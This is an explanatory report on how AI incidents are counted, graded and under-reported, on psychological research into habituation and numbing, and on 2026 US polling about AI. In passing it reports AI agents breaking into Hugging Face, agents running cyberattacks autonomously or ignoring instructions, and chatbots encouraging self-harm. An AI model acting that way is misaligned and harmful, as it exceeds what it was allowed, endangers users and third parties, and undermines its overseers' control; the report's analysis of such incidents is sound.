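The OECD doesn't mention any human review of entries, and it warns that it doesn't verify the articles. The severity label calls for particular caution because the OECD sets no numerical thresholds for it, and the model assigns it when the event first enters the monitor. If a man is hospitalized with burns and dies three weeks later, the label may still describe an injury.

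The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, which catches most of the coverage of a typical story. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. The Tempe crash was in the news again for years, including for the NTSB's findings in 2019, Vasquez's indictment in 2020 and her guilty plea in 2023. Under the monitor's present method, each of these three developments could become a new incident, so one death could be counted as four incidents. Editors at the AI Incident Database would attach all the later stories to the original entry.

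Speed also makes the monitor vulnerable to early mistakes. For the flight stoppage, the four days would have included both the first suspicions about SMART and the FAA's explanation two days later. But a false link that takes a month to disprove would remain in the monitor unless somebody removed it.

### Why the totals differ

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor in 2026, the database had 1,460 incidents, and the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor's total was about six times the database's, or about ten times if hazards are included.

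Some of the difference is real, since software can scan far more news than volunteers can read, but much of it may come from repeated reports of the same incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the dangers of chatbots, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

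Of the AI Incident Database's 12 matching entries for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were articles or statements about chatbots in general. The two searches were not identical, but the smaller collection seems to have contained more actual cases than the larger one.

The gap between 362 and 346 is probably less interesting. Both figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors date an incident by when it happened and keep adding old ones. In September 2026 they added a knife attack on three children in Zurich in October 2024, after prosecutors said that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it. That month they also added a case, reported in the news in 2022, of a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife. The totals for past years therefore keep changing, and counts made on different days can differ.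 The highest incident number doesn't show how many incidents there are either, because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers.

The Loss of Control Observatory and the companies' logs cover misbehaviour, which often harms nobody. A user might post, for example, that an agent ignored an instruction. The OECD would class most such events as hazards or not count them at all. The choice of unit matters even more with logs. OpenAI could describe the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, as 700 participating agents, or as more than 70,000 messages and files. A count of "tens of thousands" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to attacks, agents or individual actions.

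Sidhu and colleagues list how to count AI incidents as an unsolved problem. They ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether the same failure in many separate deployments is one incident or many. The 60 poisonings at the waterworks raised the same question in law.

### One scam, 1,000 victims, 40 stories

Suppose a gang makes a fake video of a famous investor and uses it to take $2,000 each from 1,000 people. Newspapers publish 28 stories in the first four days and 12 more over the next year, about the arrests, the trial and one pensioner who loses her house.

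Two other collections are narrower. *AI Hacking Incidents* (hackingincidents.ai) lists cyberattacks, including deepfake frauds, in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects failures and security flaws involving AI agents.

| Where somebody counts | Number of incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
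| AI Incident Database | 1, perhaps 2 | All 40 stories describe one campaign, but the pensioner's case could have its own entry |
| OECD monitor | 1 to 13 | The first 28 stories form one event, and each later story may become another |
| List of AI hacks | 1 | Each operation gets one entry |
| Registry of agent failures | 0 | It leaves out deepfakes |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Presumably 0 | The software did what the gang wanted |
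| Catastrophic risk in California | 0 | The loss is $2 million, and the threshold is $1 billion |
| Police records | Up to 1,000 | Each victim can file a complaint |

The second entry in the first row comes from a rule that lets editors record both a campaign and one event within it, if the event has its own date, victim or consequences. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to do this just to increase the number of records. The range in the second row depends on how often the OECD's software correctly links a story about a trial to a scam from the previous spring.

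Only the police records come close to the number of people who lost money. The AI Incident Database would still list one incident if the gang had tricked only one person. It would list 40 if 40 gangs had each tricked 25 people and each scam had one news story, even though the total would still be 1,000 victims and $2 million lost.

Many victims of deepfake scams are too embarrassed to tell the police, so victim counts are incomplete. Even so, the number of victims and the amount of money lost are the first things to check when judging whether these scams are getting worse.

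### More harm or more AI

Stanford reported 362 AI incidents for 2025, 55% more than the 233 it reported for 2024. But people also used AI much more. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues gathered. If each year's average was halfway between its first and last figures, the average rose from 220 million in 2024 to 575 million in 2025, and incidents per 100 million weekly ChatGPT users fell by about 40%, from 106 to 63.

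The 40% drop in incidents per ChatGPT user doesn't establish that AI became 40% safer, because the number of ChatGPT users has little to do with self-driving cars or deepfakes, which account for many of the incidents. Volunteers and editors also have limited time. If they could handle only 360 stories a year, the total would stay near 360 even if AI did more harm, and the rate would fall as the number of users grew.

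Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes how much harm each use of AI does, how much AI is used, and how likely somebody is to report the harm. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the guide for the AI Incident Database's editors. They borrow their remedy from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to estimate risks from incomplete reports.

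The remedy is called SORT, after the four parts of the question that an analyst must ask: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the scam, the question might be how many adults in a country (the subject) who saw the fake video (the opportunity) lost money (the risk event) in a month (the timeframe). The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the amount of exposure in each of two periods. The problem is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if neither rises.

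The researchers tried this on chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, based on the number of users and OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesirable answers in tests. From this, the researchers estimated that about 60% of the relevant conversations were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They arrived at about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

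The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers classed the problem as "mitigating". When they allowed for errors in their estimates, they got this result 59% of the time. The data could not support any classification 32% of the time, and the problem was "escalating" 10% of the time.

These estimates are shaky. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so a failure rate of 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that every other chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. The trend is more reliable than the totals, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. But the trend still depends heavily on one company's account of its own improvement. The label "mitigating" can also mislead, since it covers a year with 1.6 million more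 harmful conversations than the year before.

People who use SORT have to say what they are measuring and admit when they can't measure it. The researchers could not classify deepfake scams or cyberattacks because nobody knows the exposure. Gangs don't publish how many people they try to trick, and most failed attempts go unreported.

### Grading severity and evidence

Researchers at MIT have tried to fix another weakness, that every entry counts equally. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to score incidents reported in the AI Incident Database from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), with separate scores for different kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and breaches of human rights. One of the tracker's pages lists ten kinds of harm, but MIT lists 13 elsewhere. By September 2026 the database's numbering had reached 1,697, and MIT's *How is AI harming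 us?* gives the number of classified incidents as 1,600.

The scale builds on an earlier one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In CSET's version, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, harm is "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. The level above, "critical", involves many people, with no number specified. MIT added measurable criteria so that scores depend less on the judgement of whoever assigns them. A score of 5 on MIT's scale doesn't mean that an event passed California's threshold.

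It is hard to know how far to trust the models' scores. MIT reports that they agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is reassuring only if the experts agree often. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on just ten incidents, so a different judgement on one incident could move the result by ten percentage points. An article on the AI Incident Database site says that the tool still misclassifies some incidents. However, the tool stores a short justification for every score, so readers can check why an incident received it.

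The tracker's breakdown by type may be more useful than its scores. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to MIT, and the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share caused by AI not being good enough fell, although the number of such incidents could still have risen because the total grew. But a large part of the growth in "AI incidents" seems to come from people using fairly reliable software to deceive other people. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tracker, told TIME that trends are very hard to see because the database groups chatbots with self-driving cars.

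Neither severity nor type indicates how good the evidence is. *AI Hacking Incidents* tries to fix this by giving each attack one of three grades:

| Grade | Evidence that attackers used AI | Attacks by 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it, with evidence such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
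| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast | 33 |

If only confirmed cases counted, the total of 289 would fall by half. The site also records how many independent publishers reported each attack. Only 57 attacks had two or more, and 201 had one. An AI company's report about criminals using its model can therefore be enough for a "confirmed" grade, even if no outsider has checked the claim. The company may well be right, since it has the prompts, but the grade is based on who made the claim and on what evidence, so it is not independent proof.

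The grades also cover only whether the attackers used AI. A separate label describes how much of the attack the AI carried out. In 25 cases it ran the attack on its own, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 197 it helped a human. The first two groups together rose from 13 of 80 cases in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The rise fits what happened at Hugging Face, though investigators may also have become better at recognising an AI attacker.

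Kumar and colleagues separate real harm from demonstrations. People easily confuse the two when a researcher announces that an agent can steal emails. The team began with 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates. In 336 of these records, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm.

That percentage is almost useless as a measure of danger, as they admit. Records of real attacks nearly always involve harm and researchers' demonstrations almost never do, so the percentage depends mainly on how many demonstrations researchers publish. Removing one security blog that supplied many of the records raised it from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

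The records can also mislead about autonomy. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous agents, but only 8% of those where a human had to approve actions. Human approval may well prevent harm, but this comparison can't show it, because almost all of the records in the second group came from demonstrations and reports of security flaws. Just two came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker.

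### What never reaches a database

Incidents can be graded only if somebody records them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to be counted. Somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record. Then the record has to reach someone willing to report it, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% would be counted. If twice as many people began to recognise AI's part in harms they had suffered, the count would double even if the number of harms stayed the same.

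Harms to some victims are more likely to get through the stages and be counted than harms to others. An English-speaking customer who gets an outrageous answer from a chatbot can post it and see it in the news the same day. If a credit-scoring model in a poor country turns down people from certain districts, each applicant sees only one refusal, and the bank may replace the model before anybody spots the pattern. Governments may also suppress details of terrorist cases for security reasons. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes and describes how media attention shifts among them. It is sensible to describe the shifts as changes in media attention, since a fall in reports about privacy may only mean that editors prefer stories about deepfakes.

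Relying on posts on X brings different distortions. The people who post about a coding agent that ignored instructions are mostly those who use coding agents and like to talk about them. A hospital clerk whose software altered a form without notice is unlikely to post about it, and her employer may forbid it. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and a popular post encourages others to share similar stories. But X can reveal failures too small for newspapers to cover, which is presumably why the Observatory uses it.

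Duplicates make the database totals too high, and so do any allegations that turn out to be false. The AI Incident Database defines incidents as alleged harms, so an entry about Adam Raine's death would still count as an incident even if a jury cleared OpenAI. Settlements leave the allegations permanently unresolved. When a company settles without admitting anything, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged, but people who only count entries won't see that wording.

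Mengesha and colleagues think that under-reporting is the larger error, and that even an inflated database therefore gives a reasonable minimum count for most kinds of harm. That seems right for scams and bad medical advice, which are common and mostly private, but it is less convincing for deaths in self-driving cars, which are rare and nearly always make the news.

Researchers who compared 307 known AI incidents with company filings found that the filings named only four, so anyone who relied on them would have missed almost 99% of the incidents. This gap is partly to be expected, because companies mainly have to tell investors about matters that could affect the value of the business, and a chatbot's insult to one customer rarely does. The other 303 incidents were known only because they had been reported elsewhere, so the comparison can't show how many were never reported.

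Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases, including unrecorded ones, by comparing two lists. If each list has 300 cases and 100 appear on both, each contains a third of the other's cases. This suggests that each contains about a third of all cases, for a total of around 900. But the method works only if the lists are independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news, so a case missing from one is likely to be missing from the other, and the estimate would be too low.

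### What mandatory reporting would add

A legal duty to report would bring in cases that no journalist had heard about, and could produce better descriptions of them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack the material needed to explain an agent's mistake, such as its written reasoning and the log of its actions. Without the agents' reasoning, people would probably still believe that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include some of this material and companies to keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

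How much information a country needs about AI incidents depends on what it wants the reports for. Wei and Heim list several uses, including preventing the same failure from happening again, discovering new risks and helping insurers set prices. An engineer can prevent a repeat with one thorough report, but an insurer needs to know how often a failure happens, which can't be calculated from reports of harm without figures on use. Self-driving cars are the best example so far. American companies must report crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require companies to report how many conversations they handle on medical topics or suicide, as well as how many went wrong.

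Existing laws provide little of this. The reporting duties in California and New York cover only a handful of developers, and neither state has to publish the reports. In the EU, Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive. The woman with the false drug record and the 1,000 victims of the scam would probably not appear in any of these reports.

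Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A reporting duty that relied only on automatic monitors would have missed those, so users and employees need a way to report too. The AI Incident Database partly meets this need by accepting submissions from anyone, and the OECD has been developing a form for the same purpose.

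Mandatory reporting would create its own bias. Kumar and colleagues note that a public database of security breaches carries a warning that industries with strict disclosure laws are over-represented. If hospitals had to report AI errors and banks did not, hospitals would soon look like the more dangerous users of AI. The total would also jump in the first year of any new reporting requirement, so comparing that year with the one before would be misleading.

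## Experiments on why repeated harms draw weaker reactions

Better reporting would put more AI incidents in the news, and people might then care less about each one. Psychologists call it habituation when a reaction to a repeated stimulus weakens. Someone who moves in beside a railway may wake at every train in the first week and sleep through them all by the second month.

Before psychologists call a weaker reaction habituation, they check whether it recovers after a break and whether something new still provokes a reaction. A man who has learned to sleep through passing trains should wake to them again when they resume after a long strike, and an unfamiliar noise, such as a smoke alarm, should still wake him. If he sleeps through the alarm too, he may just be exhausted or going deaf. Repetition can also strengthen a reaction, which is called sensitisation. Repeated electric shocks can lead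 to either adaptation or sensitisation, according to *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a paper on biased online content.

People can also react weakly to an AI incident for reasons other than habituation. For example, a man who reacts little to news that a gang used cloned voices to rob pensioners may not have become used to such news.

| Effect | Why he shrugs |
|---|---|
| Habituation | He has read about this gang ten times this month |
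| Numbing by numbers | The gang robbed 40,000 people, and he can't picture them |
| Near-miss bias | The gang once rang his mother, her bank happened to stop the payment, and he decided the danger was small |
| Shifting baseline | He thinks this much fraud is normal |

Each reason would need a different remedy. A newspaper might move a reader numbed by statistics by telling one pensioner's story, but the story would have little effect on a reader who thinks such stories are normal.

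Researchers have studied all four effects, but the studies below are about corporate scandals, refugee camps, space missions and the weather, not AI. The closest example to an AI harm in these studies seems to be a false headline in which a messaging app used photo filters to build a facial recognition database for the FBI and CIA.

### The same scandal, several times

Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, and a colleague first reported the effect of repetition on moral judgement in *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2020). They found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a made-up headline if they had seen it before.

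In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) extended this to wrongdoing in general. He ran seven experiments in which 3,301 people of 55 nationalities judged business scandals, everyday misdeeds and other offences. They rated an act as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen the same description of it. In the two experiments that used corporate headlines, the difference was about three points on a scale from 0 to 100.

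Participants in those experiments read the descriptions within minutes of each other, without distractions. People normally come across a scandal over several days, among messages from friends and other posts. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tried to reproduce these everyday conditions. For 15 days, they texted five headlines a day to American adults and paid them a few cents for each reply. On the sixteenth day, 607 participants rated eight headlines they had already received and eight new ones. All 16 were false, though the participants didn't know that, and each described wrongdoing by a company or its staff, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby.

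Participants rated how unethical the acts were out of 100, giving the repeated acts an average of 79.4 and the new ones 80.9. The standardised effect was 0.12, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory. If the differences between participants follow a bell curve, this means about 55 in 100 people judged the repeated acts more leniently and 45 judged them more harshly. The experiment was only just large enough to detect such a small effect. The researchers calculated that 607 people gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points, almost exactly what they found.

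The effect grew with repetition, but each additional viewing added less. Participants saw some headlines twice and others four, eight or 16 times, counting the final survey. Each doubling lowered the rating by roughly half a point, so people rated an act about two points more leniently on the 16th viewing than on the first. If the same curve held far beyond 16, which the experiment didn't test, someone who saw a headline 1,000 times would still give the act about 75 out of 100. An effect this small doesn't support the claim that the news has made the public indifferent to AI harms.

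Pillai and colleagues also asked how angry each act made people and how unusual it seemed. Repetition lowered anger by about two points, and each point of lost anger went with about half a point less condemnation, so anger accounts for about one point of the 1.4-point drop in condemnation. Repeated acts also seemed less unusual, which accounts for another quarter of a point. These are correlations within an experiment, so they can't prove that either change caused the milder judgements. Effron's earlier work supports the role of emotion more directly, because the effect of repetition disappeared when he told participants to base their judgements on reason. A judge or regulator who has to write down reasons may therefore be less affected by repetition than somebody scrolling through the news.

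These experiments come closest of any here to measuring habituation itself. The stimulus stays the same, the feeling fades, and the early repetitions weaken it most, as they usually do in habituation. But Pillai and colleagues allow that people may also make excuses for a wrong they keep hearing about, which would lower their anger for a different reason. They also did not test whether the anger comes back after a few months without the headline.

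Participants also found repeated headlines more believable, even though they judged the wrongdoing in them less harshly. They rated the truth of repeated headlines at 51 out of 100, against 47 for new ones. This is the illusory-truth effect, which psychologists have found with many kinds of statements, and in this study it was larger than the effect on moral judgments. It could matter for false claims about AI. For example, someone who kept reading in November that an AI system had grounded America's planes would probably have become slightly less bothered by the claim while believing it slightly more.

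### Signs of public outrage

Repetition can also make an act seem worse. Someone who hears about the same scandal from several sources may conclude that everybody is furious about it and that it must be serious. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, call this an infamy inference and argue that it competes with repetition's dulling of emotion. They ran five experiments with 3,939 people, in which several news outlets or individuals appeared to have shared each scandal.

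Repetition usually dulled people's reactions more than it strengthened them. In one of the two extra experiments in that paper's online supplement, 1,003 British adults saw each repeated headline from a different news source, and they judged the acts described 1.9 points more leniently than acts in new headlines. In the other, 807 people saw different social media users share the same headline, and the difference was 3.1 points. But when Brady and Effron told participants that a repeated scandal had drawn more than a million negative reactions, repetition no longer reduced condemnation. It still dulled people's feelings, so the two processes seem to have cancelled out.

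Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study*, describes eight studies in which the virality of posts made people see a greater threat to society and express more outrage. This is compatible with Effron's results because he changed how often one person saw a story, whereas virality measures how many other people have seen it.

Public pressure on a company depends much more on how many people see a story than on how much repetition weakens each person's reaction. Suppose the audience for a story about a chatbot death grows from one million to two million, and each person sees it 16 times. The repetition lowers each person's condemnation by about two points out of 81, but twice as many people condemn the company. Repeated coverage like this would not help the company escape blame.

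A larger difficulty in applying these experiments to AI is that they showed people the same scandal again, while the worry about AI is that people will stop reacting to new ones. Adam Raine and Bowen Wan, for example, died in different ways. Pillai and colleagues predict that the effect would survive a change of wording as long as the wrongdoing is the same, but they don't address a second wrongdoing by a second company. Newspaper readers might react to the twentieth death after conversations with a chatbot as a repeat of the earlier ones, or they might react to it as a new event.

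Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by texting one group a report of a different chatbot death every few days for two months, and texting another group unrelated news. Both groups would then read about a new chatbot death and about a poisoning caused by an AI system at a waterworks. If the first group had grown used to chatbot deaths, its members would react less strongly than the second group to the new death, but about as strongly to the poisoning. If they reacted less strongly to both, they might be tired of bad news about AI in general, or of text messages.

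### More victims at once

People may also care less because a harm is too large to take in. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, argued that saving a given number of lives seems less valuable when more lives are at risk, much as an extra candle is obvious in a dark room but makes no visible difference in sunlight. They called this psychophysical numbing.

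In the first two studies, people rated aid programmes that would save a fixed number of lives, and thought a programme did more good when fewer people were at risk. For example, they preferred saving 4,500 people in a refugee camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. In the third study, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed sum of money. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

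If people think about AI like this, they will undervalue improvements to products with very many users. Changing ChatGPT to prevent 60 of the tens of thousands of suicides expected among its users each year would seem minor next to an engineer saving 60 of 70 people at a waterworks, though both would save the same number of lives.

The finding may not hold up. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate the first two of the 1997 studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and the question in the title suggests that the replication was not a clear success. The preference may also be more reasonable than it looks. A donor could take the fact that a programme reaches under 2% of a camp as a sign that it is not very well run, although that wouldn't be a reason to value the lives less.

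### One child or two

Other researchers have made the stronger claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises, so that people would be less upset by 1,000 deaths than by 100. If concern only leveled off, they would be about equally upset by both. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes these two patterns from each other and from the preference for saving a large proportion of the people at risk.

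*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reported four studies of charitable giving. The first two measured feelings with both questionnaires and bodily signals. Compassion seemed to start falling with the second child in need. In the third study, describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline. If that is right, how a journalist groups the victims may matter as much as how many there are.

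The best-known evidence that people respond more strongly to a single victim than to statistics about many comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Participants could donate some of the money they had earned for filling in a survey. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans.

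Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations. They estimated that showing people a named child rather than statistics explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and at most 0.3%, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Another team repeated a related 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no difference between their willingness to give to a single identified victim and to a single unidentified one.

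Imaginary money is easy to give away, so Maier and colleagues may have missed an effect that appears when people give real money, but a large effect should still have left some trace in a sample of 1,000. They suggest that people are insensitive to the number of victims and give about the same to one as to many. This would still be a kind of numbing, but concern would level off rather than fall. Neither replication compared one child with two, so Västfjäll and colleagues may still be right about that. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) continues to argue that people value a life less when it is one of many in danger, and that concern may actually decrease.

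None of these studies measures habituation, because the participants read about each tragedy only once. A person could be numb to a death toll of 100,000 the first time they heard of it.

The psychologist Christopher Olivola argues in an article for the British Academy that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill only a few people, so a toll that rises from five to 60 passes many of the tolls people remember, while one that rises from 1,005 to 1,060 passes hardly any. A medium-sized disaster should therefore shock people in Britain, who are not used to mass deaths, more than people in a country where they are common.

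Unlike habituation, Olivola's theory implies that frequent minor AI incidents could leave people just as horrified by a serious one, or more so. Under the theory, an incident with 15 deaths would seem small after a long run of AI incidents with 50 deaths each. But most entries in the incident databases involve a fraud, a false claim or a fake video, and nobody dies. To a reader who mostly remembers those, 15 deaths would stand out more.

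### Getting away with it

Near misses can make people less cautious by making a hazard feel less dangerous. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure, and argue that people mistake such events for successes.

In the first study, students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. Their ratings depended largely on something the manager didn't control, much as they would if people rated AI incidents by their consequences.

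In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated Mars rover in bad weather. Everyone saw the same figures on how often the rover would fail, but one group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group took more risks. The same probability of failure felt less threatening to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of it.

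It can be reasonable to worry less after a near miss. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that break-ins by AI agents seriously hurt people 1% of the time or 50% of the time. Her average estimate of the risk is about one in four. After one break-in that hurts nobody, the 1% rate becomes about twice as likely as the 50% rate, and her estimate falls to about one in six. Dillon and Tinsley's participants did not have this reason to worry less, because they already knew the odds and could learn nothing new about the rover from a near miss.

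The same event should also raise her estimate of how often agents break in. Before July 2026, a sensible person could have thought that agents would almost never attack a company unconnected to their task. The attack on Hugging Face was a reason to think such attacks are more common than that and, to a lesser extent, that they are less deadly. Someone who remembers only that nobody was hurt has missed the stronger evidence that attacks are more common.

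Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen became complacent, but people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For example, telling a family that their house came through the last three hurricanes will encourage them to stay home during the fourth, but they may leave if they also hear that the last one dropped a tree where their car is usually parked.

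This seems the most encouraging finding for anyone who wants to learn from AI incidents, because an investigator can influence how people see a near miss. "No customer data was altered" and "the agents had administrator access and chose not to alter anything" could both be true of the same break-in, though companies will naturally prefer the first description.

Near-miss bias differs from habituation because a single near miss can produce it, and because it changes how people feel about a risk rather than a harm. It may be part of what Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance in organisations, but deadlines or budgets can also lead a group into bad habits. OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking tests continue after an alert looks like near-miss bias, but the staff may equally have not understood the alert. An experiment about a Mars rover can't show which explanation is right.

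### What people call normal weather

Research on shifting baselines is unusual here because it draws on people's behaviour outside experiments. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore et al., 2019) analysed more than two billion tweets that Americans posted between 2014 and 2016. It measured how much people in each county wrote about the weather when temperatures were unusual for that place and time of year.

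People tweeted a lot about unusual heat or cold when it was new to them, but less after their county had experienced it for a few years. On average, people based their idea of normal weather on the previous two to eight years, according to Kerlin (2019), of the University of California, Davis. Temperatures that once seemed extreme could therefore seem normal within a decade. "There's a risk that we'll quickly normalize conditions we don't want to normalize," Moore told Kerlin.

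But the heat still made people miserable. Moore and colleagues found that extreme temperatures lowered the general mood of tweets even in places where people had stopped mentioning the weather. People commented less without suffering less, so this doesn't look like the habituation of the man who sleeps through the trains because they no longer disturb him.

The distinction matters when people use news coverage or social media to measure concern about AI. If posts about deepfake fraud fell by half while the number of victims stayed the same, the victims might be just as upset as before but no longer think the fraud worth posting about.

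Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study doesn't show whether people changed their views on climate change, which also depend on things like political loyalty. People who stop remarking on unusual heat may still vote for a carbon tax.

The figure of two to eight years may not apply to AI, because people feel the weather every day, whereas most know about AI incidents only from the news. If it did apply, people in 2030 would judge AI against what happened between 2022 and 2028. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so that period would include almost nothing from before chatbots were common. Unless someone had kept good records, few people would have a quieter period to compare it with.

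### Rare dots and rare threats

One set of experiments seems to show the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them to say which ones were blue. After a while the researchers made blue dots rare. Participants then began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning them about this or paying them to resist it made no difference.

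The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject harmless ones. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be why some social problems never seem to get better, since people count milder cases once the worst ones disappear.

This is good evidence that people don't simply lose interest in a problem over time. But it isn't evidence against habituation to AI harms, because the participants sorted things into categories and didn't report how strongly they felt about them. AI incidents have also become more common, not rarer. In one version of the dot experiment, the researchers made blue dots more common instead, and people's idea of blue became narrower. If judgements about AI work the same way, people's idea of an AI incident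 will become narrower as the number of incidents grows, which is close to what the habituation argument predicts.

The direction of the effect also depends on whether people find out when they are wrong. People searching for targets such as guns in luggage usually miss a larger share of them as they become rarer, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found both patterns with similar materials. As targets became rare, participants called fewer doubtful cases targets if they were told after each answer whether it was correct, and more if they were not.

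The people who grade chatbot answers or edit incident databases rarely get such feedback, because no outside authority tells them which answers were really harmful. If a company improves its chatbot so that dangerous replies become rare, its graders may start to mark mildly unwise replies as dangerous, and the recorded failure rate will fall more slowly than the true one. The opposite could happen at a database that receives more stories every year. A false claim in a patient's notes might have seemed worth submitting in 2022 but too minor by 2027, and the total would then rise more slowly than the harm. Editors could check for this by regrading a sample of old cases each year without looking at their earlier decisions.

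## How the public, companies and governments reacted in 2026

Americans were about as gloomy about AI in September 2026 as in March, and gloomier than in the spring of 2025. Reporters had connected AI with February's Tumbler Ridge shooting and Minab school strike, and with July's Hugging Face break-in. Yet Americans had not grown calmer about AI between March and September, as they might have if repeated harms weaken people's reactions.

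### The same question before and after July

A change between two polls is hard to interpret unless the same organisation asked the same question both times. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same question every year since 2021, and Gallup (2026) has figures going back to 2023. These are the best evidence of the long-term trend, but Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, before the break-in.

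Two shorter poll series cover the months around July. Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and published new answers to the same question on 30 September. Reuters and Ipsos have asked their question since March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Pollster | Gloomy answer | Share of Americans who gave it |
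|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September 2026 |

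The two-point fall in Quinnipiac's poll after July is too small to distinguish from chance. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change could be between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could also be chance, although 39% was the highest figure since March. So the most publicised AI incident of the summer seems to have had little effect on general opinion.

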